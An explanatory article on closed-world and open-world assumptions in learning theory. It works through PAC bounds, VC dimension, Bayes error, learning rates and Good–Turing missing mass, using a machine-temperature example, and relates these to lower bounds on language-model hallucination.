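# Closed-world and open-world assumptions in learning theory, and whether a learner's errors can be eliminated

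## What do "closed world" and "open world" mean for a learner?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule drawn from examples will do on other cases. A learner is anything that produces such a rule, whether a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program. Guarantees in the field depend on how the examples relate to the cases that come later. In a closed world, the later cases come from the same source as the training examples. In an open world, the learner's surroundings and tasks have no fixed bounds, and nothing ensures that the future will resemble the past.

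The choice between a closed-world and an open-world assumption strongly affects whether a learner can eliminate its errors or only reduce them. But "closed world", "open world" and "eliminate its errors" each have several meanings in the literature, and some disagreements about the answer come from people using different meanings.

### The learning set-up

Suppose a learner must determine the temperatures at which a machine is safe to run. It has a log of past readings, all between 0 and 40 degrees, each marked "safe" or "unsafe". The learner knows that the safe temperatures form one unbroken interval, but not where its lower and upper limits are.

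The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard vocabulary for such problems. Its example is a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good. A case x is one papaya, or one temperature. A labelling function f assigns the correct answer f(x) to each case. The training data are a finite sequence of cases with their correct answers. From them the learner produces a rule h, which gives an answer h(x) to every possible case, including those missing from the log. Test cases are the ones later used to judge the rule.

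Where do the cases come from? The theory supposes a distribution D, which fixes how probable each possible case is. Every training case is a separate draw from D, and so is every test case. The usual shorthand for this is i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". D can be any distribution at all, and the learner knows neither D nor f; its only access to either is through the training data. The error rate of a rule is then the probability that it gets a fresh case wrong:

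error rate of h = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

The last few words matter. A rule has no error rate on its own, only an error rate under some stated distribution.

Suppose, for example, that all temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees are equally likely and that the machine is safe from 10 degrees up to some limit above 40. The log has unsafe readings at 3 and 8 and safe ones at 12, 19, 27 and 38. A cautious learner might choose the smallest interval that covers the safe readings, 12 to 38. That rule wrongly rejects the temperatures between 10 and 12 and between 38 and 40, which make up 4 of the 40 degrees, so its error rate is 10%.

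A rule can fit the log perfectly and still predict badly. Suppose a rule labels only the exact temperatures logged as safe "safe" and everything else "unsafe". It makes no mistakes on the training data, but its error rate on new readings is 75%, because three quarters of the range is safe and a new reading will almost never exactly match an old one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use a similar memorising rule, wrong half the time in their version, to illustrate overfitting, which is excellent performance on the training data but poor performance on the source behind them. Their remedy is to have the learner choose its rule from a set fixed in advance, called a hypothesis class. For the machine, the natural class is the set of all intervals. The true rule is an interval, so it belongs to this class, which makes the problem what the field calls realizable.

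### The two assumptions

In the set-up above, training and test cases come from the same distribution D. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, calls this the closed-world assumption, under which what held in past data applies in full to future cases. The assumption doesn't require the learner to know D or to have seen every case, and the learner can still make errors while its data are scarce.

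Xu's open-world assumption has two parts. With unbounded space and time, the future may not align with the past, and a system's experience may not apply directly to the situations it meets later. With unbounded tasks, the system has to deal with a wide range of jobs that nobody had defined when it came into existence. Xu's illustration is a machine for exploring an unfamiliar planet, which cannot count on conditions there being like those on Earth. (Xu goes on to argue that hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods by language models, is inevitable under this assumption.)

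The open-world assumption concerns the reach of experience, which is always finite, so any summary of it stays open to revision. The assumption removes the guarantee that future cases will resemble past ones, but a learner in an open world might still meet only familiar cases for years. Xu explicitly denies that the world is chaotic, since no agent could adapt at all in a wholly unstable environment.

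If the machine is moved to a hotter building, where the temperature sometimes reaches 60 degrees, its limits do not change, but the log no longer covers all the temperatures it will meet. The log stops at 40, so an upper limit of 45 fits it exactly as well as one of 90. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes interpolation, where the input is similar to the training data, from extrapolation, where it is not, and describes failure under extrapolation as "almost guaranteed", which is too strong as a general rule. If another machine's log had a single unsafe reading at 37 and a safe one at some lower temperature, the learner could conclude that 60 degrees is unsafe, and 600 too. The readings alone do not support that conclusion. It also depends on the assumption that the safe temperatures form one interval, and if that assumption is false,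 the answer at 60 degrees may be wrong.

In the hotter building, the past regularity (the machine's two limits) still holds, but the distribution of temperatures has changed. Xu's definition is therefore loose in treating "the distributions match" and "past regularities stay valid" as the same condition. The i.i.d. set-up requires matching distributions, which is the more demanding condition, so the machine has left its closed world even though the machine itself is unchanged.

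### Rival uses of the words

In logic, "closed world" has an older, separate meaning. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasted two ways of answering questions from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any positive fact it cannot prove as false, so if an airline's database shows no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, only what follows from the database counts as an answer, so the missing flight leaves the question undecided. A learner's closed world does not require complete records, as Reiter's does, and even six readings from the right source are a legitimate sample. Xu distinguishes the two meanings in a footnote.

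Researchers who build classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, mostly have the list of classes in mind. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, call a problem "closed set" when every class that appears in testing was already known during training, and "open set" when unknown classes can turn up. A program that has learned to tell dogs from birds and frogs may receive a picture of a raccoon. None of its class names is then correct, and the right output is "unknown". They also propose a measure:

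openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are the ones the program has to identify. With ten classes in training, the same ten as targets and thirty in testing, openness comes to 1 − √(20/40), or about 29%. If testing adds no new class, it is zero.

A problem can have a closed set without a closed world, and vice versa. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a program that learns from photographs of dogs and then faces drawings of dogs. The drawings introduce no new class, but they come from a new source. A closed world can also lack a closed set. Training and test cases may share one distribution in which some class is so rare that, by chance, the training sample contains no instance of it, and the learner then encounters that class for the first time in testing.

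Specialists use these terms inconsistently. Valdenegro-Toro gives "open world" as another name for the open-set assumption. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the closed world as one where the training and test classes are the same, but elsewhere describes it as a stationary environment with a model that stays fixed after deployment, which assumes considerably more. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) reserves "open-world" for systems that learn the unfamiliar classes, and calls a system that only rejects them an open-set recognizer. The description of *Open-World Vision*, a 2026 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR, contrasts the open world with "fixed, known data distributions" and fixed labels. Taken literally, "known" would exclude the textbook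 set-up from the closed world, because there the learner knows nothing about D beyond its sample.

Zhou's *Open-environment Machine Learning* (2022) gives the fullest list of what can change. It describes four things that conventional studies hold constant, and illustrates them mainly with a network of sensors that monitors a forest for disease. The classes can change when an invasive insect brings a disease new to the region. The features, or the measurements that describe each case, can change as batteries run out and staff install new sensors. The distribution can change if engineers built the model from summer readings and want it to work in winter. The objective can change when the operators have enough accuracy and begin to care more about saving energy. Like Xu, Zhou limits how much can change. If the distribution could shift arbitrarily at every moment, learning would in general be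 impossible, so Zhou assumes that the present observation resembles recent ones.

*What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) sorts the uses of the term in AI research into partially open and fully open worlds. Xu thinks that only a fully open world can be used to evaluate intelligence, and that a partially open one risks drawing attention to skills for particular problems. In Xu's view, partially open and closed worlds can still be useful research tools if researchers examine what their systems take for granted. An open-set test in which new classes appear but the task never varies would presumably count as partially open.

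| Use of the term | What the closed version holds fixed | What the open version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world for a learner (Xu) | The distribution behind training and test cases | Unfamiliar situations and tasks, without bound |
| Closed world in logic (Reiter) | The set of true facts: whatever has no proof is false | True facts that the database lacks |
| Closed set (Scheirer and colleagues) | The list of classes | Classes that appear only in testing |
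| Close environment (Zhou) | Classes, features, distribution and objective | A change in any of these |

### What would count as eliminating errors

Two theorems about language models can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other. As Xu recounts, Z. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that for any language model there is a possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good data, with suitable algorithms, can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. These results are compatible because infinitely many inputs may have a tiny total probability, so a model can be wrong on all of them and still rarely be wrong in use. The theorems concern different senses of eliminating errors, and at least four such senses are worth separating.

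The most demanding standard is correctness on every possible input, which means h(x) = f(x) for every x, however improbable. The machine must get both limits exactly right. The distribution doesn't matter, so the machine fails if it gives one wrong answer, even about a temperature that will never occur.

Most of the theory in the i.i.d. tradition has a more modest target, which is to get the error rate below any chosen level, given enough data. A learner that reaches such a level can still make many mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand means about a thousand mistakes in a million cases. Even a learner with an error rate of exactly zero can be wrong on cases that D never produces. If the machine's true limits are 10 and 45 degrees, the interval from 10 to 40 has an error rate of zero under the log's distribution but is wrong about 41 degrees. For a learner that runs continuously, the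 corresponding target is that the number of mistakes so far, divided by the number of cases so far, should fall towards zero in the long run.

Suppose a continuous learner faces an endless run of cases and finds out the correct answer after each one. It could also aim to make only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on it is never wrong again, though it may be unable to tell that it has passed that point. This goal is stricter than having the share of errors fall towards zero. A learner that errs on every square-numbered case (1, 4, 9 and so on) never stops making mistakes, but after a million cases it has made only 1,000, a share of 0.1% that keeps falling.

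In the remaining sense, the learner may abstain, or decline to answer, and the aim is to make no errors on the cases it does answer. With the log above, it could answer "unsafe" for everything up to 8 degrees, "safe" from 12 to 38, and "I don't know" for the rest. None of those answers can be wrong, because the safe temperatures form one interval. The hotter building causes no errors either, because the learner abstains at 60 degrees. A learner that never answers does equally well by this standard, so having no errors means little without knowing what share of cases the learner answered. Xu similarly complains about excessive caution, arguing that a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and that x*2=x+x should not reply "I don't know" when asked for 1*2.

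## If training and test cases share a source, how far can errors be driven down?

In a closed world, a learner can usually lower its error rate by collecting more examples, and learning theorists can often calculate how many it needs. Computer scientists commonly trace this style of calculation to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant wanted to know which kinds of program a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps, and he counted a program as learned if it was acquired by any means other than explicit programming.

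Valiant gives the example of an urn with a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if there are only S types, a modest sample will probably include the types that make up nearly all of the urn, whatever their proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, where ln is the natural logarithm, the chance is below 1/h that the types missing from the sample make up more than 1/h of the urn. With ten types and h = 100, 2,921 draws give a better than 99% chance that any missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn.

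### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant's guarantee allows for two kinds of failure. The sample may be too unlucky to be useful, and even a good sample leaves a small part of the distribution unseen. The definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning allows for both. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough examples, produces a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately correct" to ε. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every distribution D and every true rule in the class. This makes the guarantee uniform, so someone who knows nothing about D can work out in advance how much data to collect.

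Suppose the class H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, the true rule is one of them (the realizable case), and the learner picks any rule that fits all n training examples. At least one such rule exists, because the true rule fits them all.

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A particular bad rule answers a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent draws, so it answers all n correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The learner can end up with a bad rule only if at least one bad rule survives in this way. There are at most |H| of them, and the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. So

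P[the learner's rule is bad] ≤ |H| e^(−εn).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so 1,843 examples are enough. The chance that a rule with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes on that many examples is about nine in a billion. Even if all million rules were this inaccurate, the chance that any of them would make no mistakes would be under 1%.

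| Rules in the class | Error rate allowed (ε) | Chance of failure allowed (δ) | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1% | 1,843 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 18,421 |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.1% | 2,073 |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 1% | 3,224 |

Cutting the error rate ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many examples. Raising the confidence level or considering more candidate rules requires far fewer extra examples, because δ and |H| enter the formula only through their logarithms. The required number of examples grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so the formula never guarantees an error rate of zero.

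The derivation depends on the closed-world assumption when it uses a rule's being "bad", which describes its performance on test cases, to draw a conclusion about its probability of surviving the training cases. The two are connected only because training and test cases both come from D.

Running time is often a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, one for every program exactly 1,000 bits long, the formula gives a sample size of only 69,776 at ε = δ = 0.01. But a learner that tried the programs one by one would not finish in any practical amount of time. For this reason Valiant also required the running time to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

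*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that Valiant's original definition was also stricter about mistakes than the PAC definition. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, though it may ask whether any case it names is positive. It may miss a small share of the positive cases, but it must never label a negative case positive. Hanneke and colleagues prove that fewer classes are learnable under this definition than under the PAC one.

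Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that a machine has infinitely many settings, and either all of them are safe or all but one are. A PAC learner can call every setting safe until it sees an unsafe one. The training data will probably reveal a faulty setting that comes up often, and missing one that comes up rarely barely affects the error rate. On Valiant's terms, the learner sees only safe examples and can ask only finitely many questions, which may all miss the faulty setting. It therefore can't call nearly every setting safe and also guarantee that it is never wrong. This class is PAC-learnable only because PAC learning tolerates rare mistakes.

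### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The class of all temperature intervals is infinite, so the formula for finite classes gives no answer for it. Intervals are nevertheless easy to learn. The cautious learner, which chooses the smallest interval covering its safe readings, can be wrong only in the two gaps between its own limits and the true ones. Now mark off a strip of temperatures just inside each true limit, each with probability ε/2. If the log has a reading in both strips, the two gaps together have a probability of at most ε. (If the whole safe range has a probability below ε, the learner is within its target anyway.)

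All n readings miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn/2). The chance that either strip is empty is therefore at most 2e^(−εn/2), and n ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ) readings are enough to keep this chance to at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 1,060 readings, fewer than the number calculated for a million arbitrary rules.

The size of a class is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. A better one is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, an interval can contain both of the temperatures 12 and 27, neither of them, or either one alone, so intervals can label the pair in all four ways. If 19 is added, no interval can contain 12 and 27 while leaving out 19. With any three temperatures, an interval that contains the lowest and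 the highest must also contain the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

Intervals also have two adjustable parameters, but a class's VC dimension doesn't always equal its number of parameters. A rule that labels x "safe" whenever sin(θx) is positive has only one parameter, θ, yet the class of all such rules has infinite VC dimension. For any n, there is a set of n points that these rules can label in every possible way.

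For problems with two possible answers, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is d, the number of examples a learner needs in the realizable case is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, and at most another constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Infinite VC dimension rules out a uniform guarantee. Suppose a class can label some set of 2n cases in every possible way, and D makes those cases equally likely. After n examples, the learner has seen at most half of them. For each unseen case, the class contains rules that fit all the data but disagree about that case, so the learner can only guess. By a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, for any learning method the class contains a rule that, if true, gives the learner an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.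 If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set of cases exists for every n, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions.

A finite VC dimension prevents this because the class can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large set. Intervals can label 100 different temperatures in only 5,051 of about 10³⁰ possible ways. The proof compares each rule's mistakes on the training data with its mistakes on an imagined second sample of the same size. Only the labellings of those finitely many cases then matter, so the proof can add up the probabilities much as it would for a finite class.

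Such guarantees always concern a particular hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that many standard learning methods take both data and a hypothesis class as inputs, and that theory can justify these methods only relative to the class they are given. Collecting more data will not correct a bad choice of class.

### Errors that remain with unlimited data

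So far we have assumed that each input determines its correct answer and that the true rule is among those the learner can choose. If either assumption fails, the error rate can stay above zero no matter how much data the learner has, even though training and test cases share a source.

Suppose the machine's safety also depends on humidity, which nobody records. Below 10 degrees it is always unsafe. From 10 to 40 degrees it is safe 96% of the time, and the temperature gives no hint about the other 4%. The textbook set-up can accommodate this by letting each draw from D produce a case together with its answer, so that the same temperature may be safe on one occasion and unsafe on another. The best possible predictor gives the more probable answer at each temperature, and the error rate that remains is the Bayes error:

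Bayes error = the average over cases x of the smaller of P[safe | x] and P[unsafe | x].

If all temperatures from 0 to 40 are equally likely, the Bayes error is ¾ × 4%, or 3%. Even a learner that knew the true probabilities exactly would be wrong that often. Adding a humidity sensor might help, but it would change the inputs, and the result would be a different learning problem with its own Bayes error.

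Suppose instead that humidity doesn't matter, and that the machine vibrates dangerously between 22 and 24 degrees but is safe elsewhere from 10 to 40. Temperature alone now determines whether the machine is safe, so the Bayes error is zero. But a learner restricted to single intervals cannot represent a safe range with a gap in it. The best it can do is call everything from 10 to 40 safe, which is wrong on 2 of the 40 degrees, so its error rate cannot fall below 5% however long its log is.

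Both problems fit into one equation:

error rate = Bayes error + (best in class − Bayes error) + (learner's rule − best in class).

Here "best in class" is the lowest error rate of any rule in the hypothesis class. More data can shrink only the last term. A larger class can shrink the middle one, and a class that allowed two separate safe intervals would remove it in the vibrating machine example. But that class has VC dimension 4 instead of 2, so the learner would need more data to choose well. If the class included all possible rules, its VC dimension would be infinite and the uniform guarantee would no longer hold.

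In the non-realizable case, where every rule in the class makes mistakes, the learner aims for an error rate within ε of the best rule's, which takes more data. For a finite class, (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples suffice. With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 382,000 examples, compared with 1,843 in the realizable case, and making ε ten times smaller raises it to about 38 million. More data is needed because the learner can no longer eliminate a rule after a single mistake. It may have to distinguish a rule that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 6% of the time, and sampling noise can hide a difference that small until the sample is large.

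Bayesian statisticians make a related distinction. They call a problem M-closed if M, the set of models under consideration, includes the process that generates the data, and M-open if it does not. Some reserve "M-open" for problems where nobody can write down the process, and use "M-complete" where somebody could write it down but leaves it out of M for convenience.

A problem is M-closed if the true model is among the learner's candidates, whether or not the world is closed. The vibrating machine's training and test cases come from one source, but learning its safe temperatures is an M-open problem for a learner that considers only intervals. Moving the original machine to a hotter building takes it out of its closed world, but finding its safe interval remains an M-closed problem because the true interval is still among the candidates. An M-closed problem also need not be realizable. One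 candidate model might be "unsafe below 10 degrees, safe with probability 96% above". If the machine behaves that way, the problem is M-closed, but the Bayes error is 3%, so no rule answers every case correctly.

### Universal consistency

A learner can also do without a fixed hypothesis class. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, studied predictors that take a weighted average of the training answers, with weights that depend on where the training cases lie. The best-known example uses nearest neighbours. To predict whether the machine is safe at 23 degrees, the learner takes a majority vote among the k logged readings closest to 23. k grows with the log, but more slowly, so each vote draws on more readings from a narrower range.

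Stone proved that with suitable weights the error rate approaches the Bayes error as the data increase, whatever the distribution, a property called universal consistency. His result applies to cases described by a fixed, finite number of measurements, and later researchers found universally consistent learners for much more general spaces. In the vibrating machine example, a nearest-neighbour learner will eventually detect the dangerous band between 22 and 24 degrees, even without prior information that safe ranges can have gaps. With a universally consistent learner, the middle term of the equation approaches zero as the data increase, but the Bayes error remains.

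It also doesn't specify how many readings the learner will need. Suppose the machine alternates between safe and unsafe every thousandth of a degree, which makes 40,000 stripes between 0 and 40. With 1,843 evenly scattered readings, the nearest one to a new temperature is on average about eleven stripes away, so its label is almost no help in predicting the new one, and the learner will be wrong about half the time. With enough readings to fill every stripe many times over, the learner will do well. But for any number of readings fixed in advance, a machine with fine enough stripes would bring the error rate back to about half.

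A uniform guarantee requires one number of examples that suffices for every distribution, whereas universal consistency allows the number to depend on the distribution. Since the learner doesn't know the distribution, it doesn't know how many examples it needs. Because the number can vary with the distribution, universal consistency doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, even though it covers classes of infinite VC dimension.

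Universal consistency is such a weak requirement that a learner can meet it without generalising at all. The memorising rule that failed so badly on exact temperatures repeats the answers it has seen and gives a default answer to everything else. If the possible cases can be listed one after another, as whole numbers can, this rule is universally consistent, because the total probability of the cases it hasn't seen tends to zero as the data grow.

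### How fast errors fall

A guarantee with no bound on the number of examples needed may seem useless, but PAC theory's uniform guarantee may be too pessimistic. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that it is, because it lets the worst distribution change with the number of examples. In practice, the source usually stays fixed while the learner collects more data from it. It is then natural to study the learning curve, which is the expected error rate under one distribution as the number of examples grows.

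The two views can give very different results for the machine with one possibly faulty setting. Let p be the probability that a reading comes from the faulty setting. A learner that answers "safe" until it sees the fault has an expected error rate of p(1 − p)ⁿ after n examples. If p is 1%, this is about one in 2.3 million after 1,000 examples, and it keeps shrinking exponentially. But the value of p that maximizes the error rate at n = 1,000 is about 0.1%, which gives one in 2,700. This worst value of p gets smaller as n grows, so the worst-case error rate falls only in proportion to 1/n, even though the error rate for every fixed p falls exponentially.

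Bousquet and colleagues ask how fast the error rate can be made to fall for every distribution, if the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution. For realizable problems, they prove that only three answers are possible (leaving aside trivial classes of one or two rules):

- **Exponential:** the error rate is at most C·e^(−cn), so it costs roughly as many extra examples to get from 1% to 0.1% as from 0.1% to 0.01%. Every finite class has this rate.
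- **Linear:** the error rate falls like C/n, and a tenfold reduction costs about ten times the data. A single temperature limit that can be any real number has this rate.
- **Arbitrarily slow:** the error rate still tends to zero, but for any speed named in advance, however slow, there is a distribution for which the learner does worse infinitely often. The class of all rules on the real line is an example.

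The difference between exponential and linear rates can be seen in a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent names cases one at a time, the learner guesses each answer, and the opponent then declares the true answer, which must leave at least one rule in the class that fits everything declared so far. If the rule is a temperature limit that can be any real number, the opponent can make the learner wrong every time. It names a temperature in the middle of the range where the limit could still lie, and because either answer leaves a smaller range to halve again, it can always declare the opposite of the learner's guess. If the opponent can force errors forever, the class has what Bousquet and colleagues call an infinite Littlestone tree, and its rate is linear at best.

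Now suppose the limit must be a whole number, zero or higher, and the cases are whole numbers too. The learner can guess "below the limit" until it is wrong. That one mistake shows the limit is no higher than that case, so only finitely many limits remain and the mistakes must stop. This class has an exponential rate, although its VC dimension is 1, the same as when the limit can be any real number.

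The slow classes have a larger structure called an infinite VCL tree. In round k, the opponent names k cases at once and can still choose any of the 2ᵏ ways of answering them.

A class of rules can have an exponential universal rate without being PAC learnable. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which cases are arranged in separate blocks of one, two, three and more, with no largest block. The class contains every rule that answers "yes" to some selection of cases within a single block and "no" to everything else. Its VC dimension is infinite, so it isn't PAC learnable. Yet the first "yes" the learner sees identifies the block and leaves only finitely many possible rules, so the learner can achieve an exponential rate for every fixed distribution. The choice of method also matters more for universal rates than in PAC learning. If a class is PAC learnable, any learner that picks a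 rule from the class that fits the data will succeed. But Bousquet and colleagues found that for some classes with an exponential universal rate, some learners that pick rules this way are arbitrarily slow.

In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) extended the theory to problems that aren't realizable. They studied the excess error, which is the gap between the learner's error rate and that of the best rule in the class. They found four possible rates at which it falls, and the same trees determine which rate applies to an infinite class.

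| Hypothesis class | Error rate in realizable problems | Excess error without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | Like 1/n | Faster than 1/√n, by an unspecified margin |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

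In the last column, even a learner that improves quickly approaches only the error rate of the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 5% of the time, the learner's error rate approaches 5% rather than zero.

In realizable problems the error rate can approach zero but may never reach it. Bousquet and colleagues show that for any class of at least three rules, no learner can beat an exponential rate on every distribution. Because an exponential curve never reaches zero, every learner has some distribution under which its expected error rate never settles at exactly zero.

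A particular learner can still reach zero errors if there are few enough possible cases. Suppose a machine's thermometer shows only whole degrees from 0 to 40, all equally likely, and each reading determines whether the machine is safe. A log of 400 readings will include all 41 values more than 99% of the time, and a learner that has memorised which values are safe will make no further mistakes in that closed world. But the learner can know it has finished only if it also knows that a 42nd value is impossible, which it cannot learn from the log.

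## Why do rare cases keep causing errors even in a closed world?

A thermometer that shows only 41 values will soon have shown them all, but other sources take far longer to exhaust. Someone who records the words in newspapers or the faults in a large fleet of machines will keep finding new ones for years, even if the source never changes. When a new one appears, the learner has no direct evidence about it.

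### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, define the missing mass as the total probability of all the cases that are absent from the sample. In other words, it is the probability that the next case will be one the learner has never seen. It might seem impossible to measure, since it concerns precisely the cases that nobody has observed. But Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during his wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953:

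missing mass ≈ cases seen exactly once ÷ all observations.

Suppose a repair firm has logged the faults behind 10,000 call-outs, and 1,200 of those faults appear in the log exactly once. The estimated chance that the next call-out involves a fault that isn't in the log is 1,200 ÷ 10,000, or 12%.

This works because the observations are i.i.d., so any of the 10,000 call-outs could equally well have come last. If a call-out's fault appears only once in the log, the firm would have found it new after seeing the other 9,999. This is true of 1,200 call-outs, so 1,200 in 10,000 is a fair estimate of how often a new fault follows 9,999 earlier call-outs.

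Algebra leads to the same result. A fault with probability p is absent from n observations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its contribution to the expected value of the estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, and the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average.

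The estimate from a single sample can be further off, but McAllester and Ortiz proved a limit on the error, which the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) restates. With 10,000 observations, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. With a million, it is within about half a point.

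### How slowly the missing mass shrinks

If there were 1,000 equally likely faults, 10,000 call-outs would leave an expected missing mass of less than 0.005%. Heavy-tailed distributions behave very differently, because they spread much of their probability over a great many rare cases. Under Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow, the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. For a million items that follow this law exactly, the formula above gives these values:

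| Observations | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 15% |
| 10 million | 2.6% |

At first, each tenfold increase in data lowers the share of new observations that are of unseen items by only about 16 percentage points. Even when there are as many observations as items, about one in seven new observations is of an item the learner hasn't seen. The rarest item has a probability of about one in 14 million, so a learner would need about 14 million observations to expect to see it once.

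### Patterns and arbitrary facts

An unseen case doesn't always cause an error. If a machine's log records exact temperatures, practically every reading is unique and every future reading will be new, so the missing mass is 100%. The interval learner still does well because the safe temperatures follow a pattern that it can extend to new readings.

Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a learner predict the ones it hasn't seen. Suppose 12% of the questions a learner gets about birthdays concern people who aren't in its data. It can memorise the birthdays it has seen, but for everyone else it can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 tries. If it must always answer, its error rate will be about 12%. Its hypothesis class doesn't narrow down the unseen birthdays, because any assignment of birthdays to people is possible. Even if the learner only had to say whether each person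 was born before July, the VC dimension would equal the number of people.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can work out a systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, without having read it anywhere, but it can't work out an arbitrary one, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

### Calibration and the lower bound

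A language model is a probability distribution over texts that can be used to predict or write text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala asked how often such a model would state falsehoods if everything in its training text were true and the world never changed.

Kalai and Vempala's answer depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is "30% chance of rain". For a language model, they group all the statements that the model produces with the same probability z. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group have an average probability of z in the source of its training text. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make it calibrated. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. For example, a model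 that gives every plausible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated, although nearly everything it writes is false.

Suppose the missing mass, the share of the source's probability that falls on facts outside the training data, is 12%. A model that only repeats statements from its training data never states a falsehood, but it assigns no probability to those missing facts, so its miscalibration is at least 12%. A calibrated model has to put roughly 12% of its probability on statements outside that data. If it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, almost all of that 12% falls on falsehoods.

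Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a bound that holds with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and the monofact rate is the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n. Suppose a model has a million training documents, a monofact rate of 12% and a miscalibration of 2%. If there are enough false statements to make the third term negligible, the model hallucinates at least 9.3% of the time. With 10,000 documents and the same two rates, the last term is 7 percentage points, and the lower bound falls to 3%.

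The bound requires the documents to be drawn independently from a fixed source, and each must contain at most one fact and no errors. It also requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, given the training data, and to have the same expected probability. Kalai and Vempala relax this last condition somewhat, but the bound becomes useless if many facts are predictable, as they would be if people ate the same lunch every day.

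The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements about lunches. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, so the bound gives little reason to expect invented references. Language models were notorious for inventing them anyway, which suggests that some hallucinations have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

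Kalai and Vempala argue that even a very large body of text can contain many facts that appear only once, because in power-law distributions a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, even as the data grow. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the monofact rate is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of observations, not by the number of distinct items. In the Zipf example, the share of distinct items seen only once falls from 87% after 10,000 observations to 69% after a million, but the missing mass falls from 47% to 15%.

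### Tests and replies

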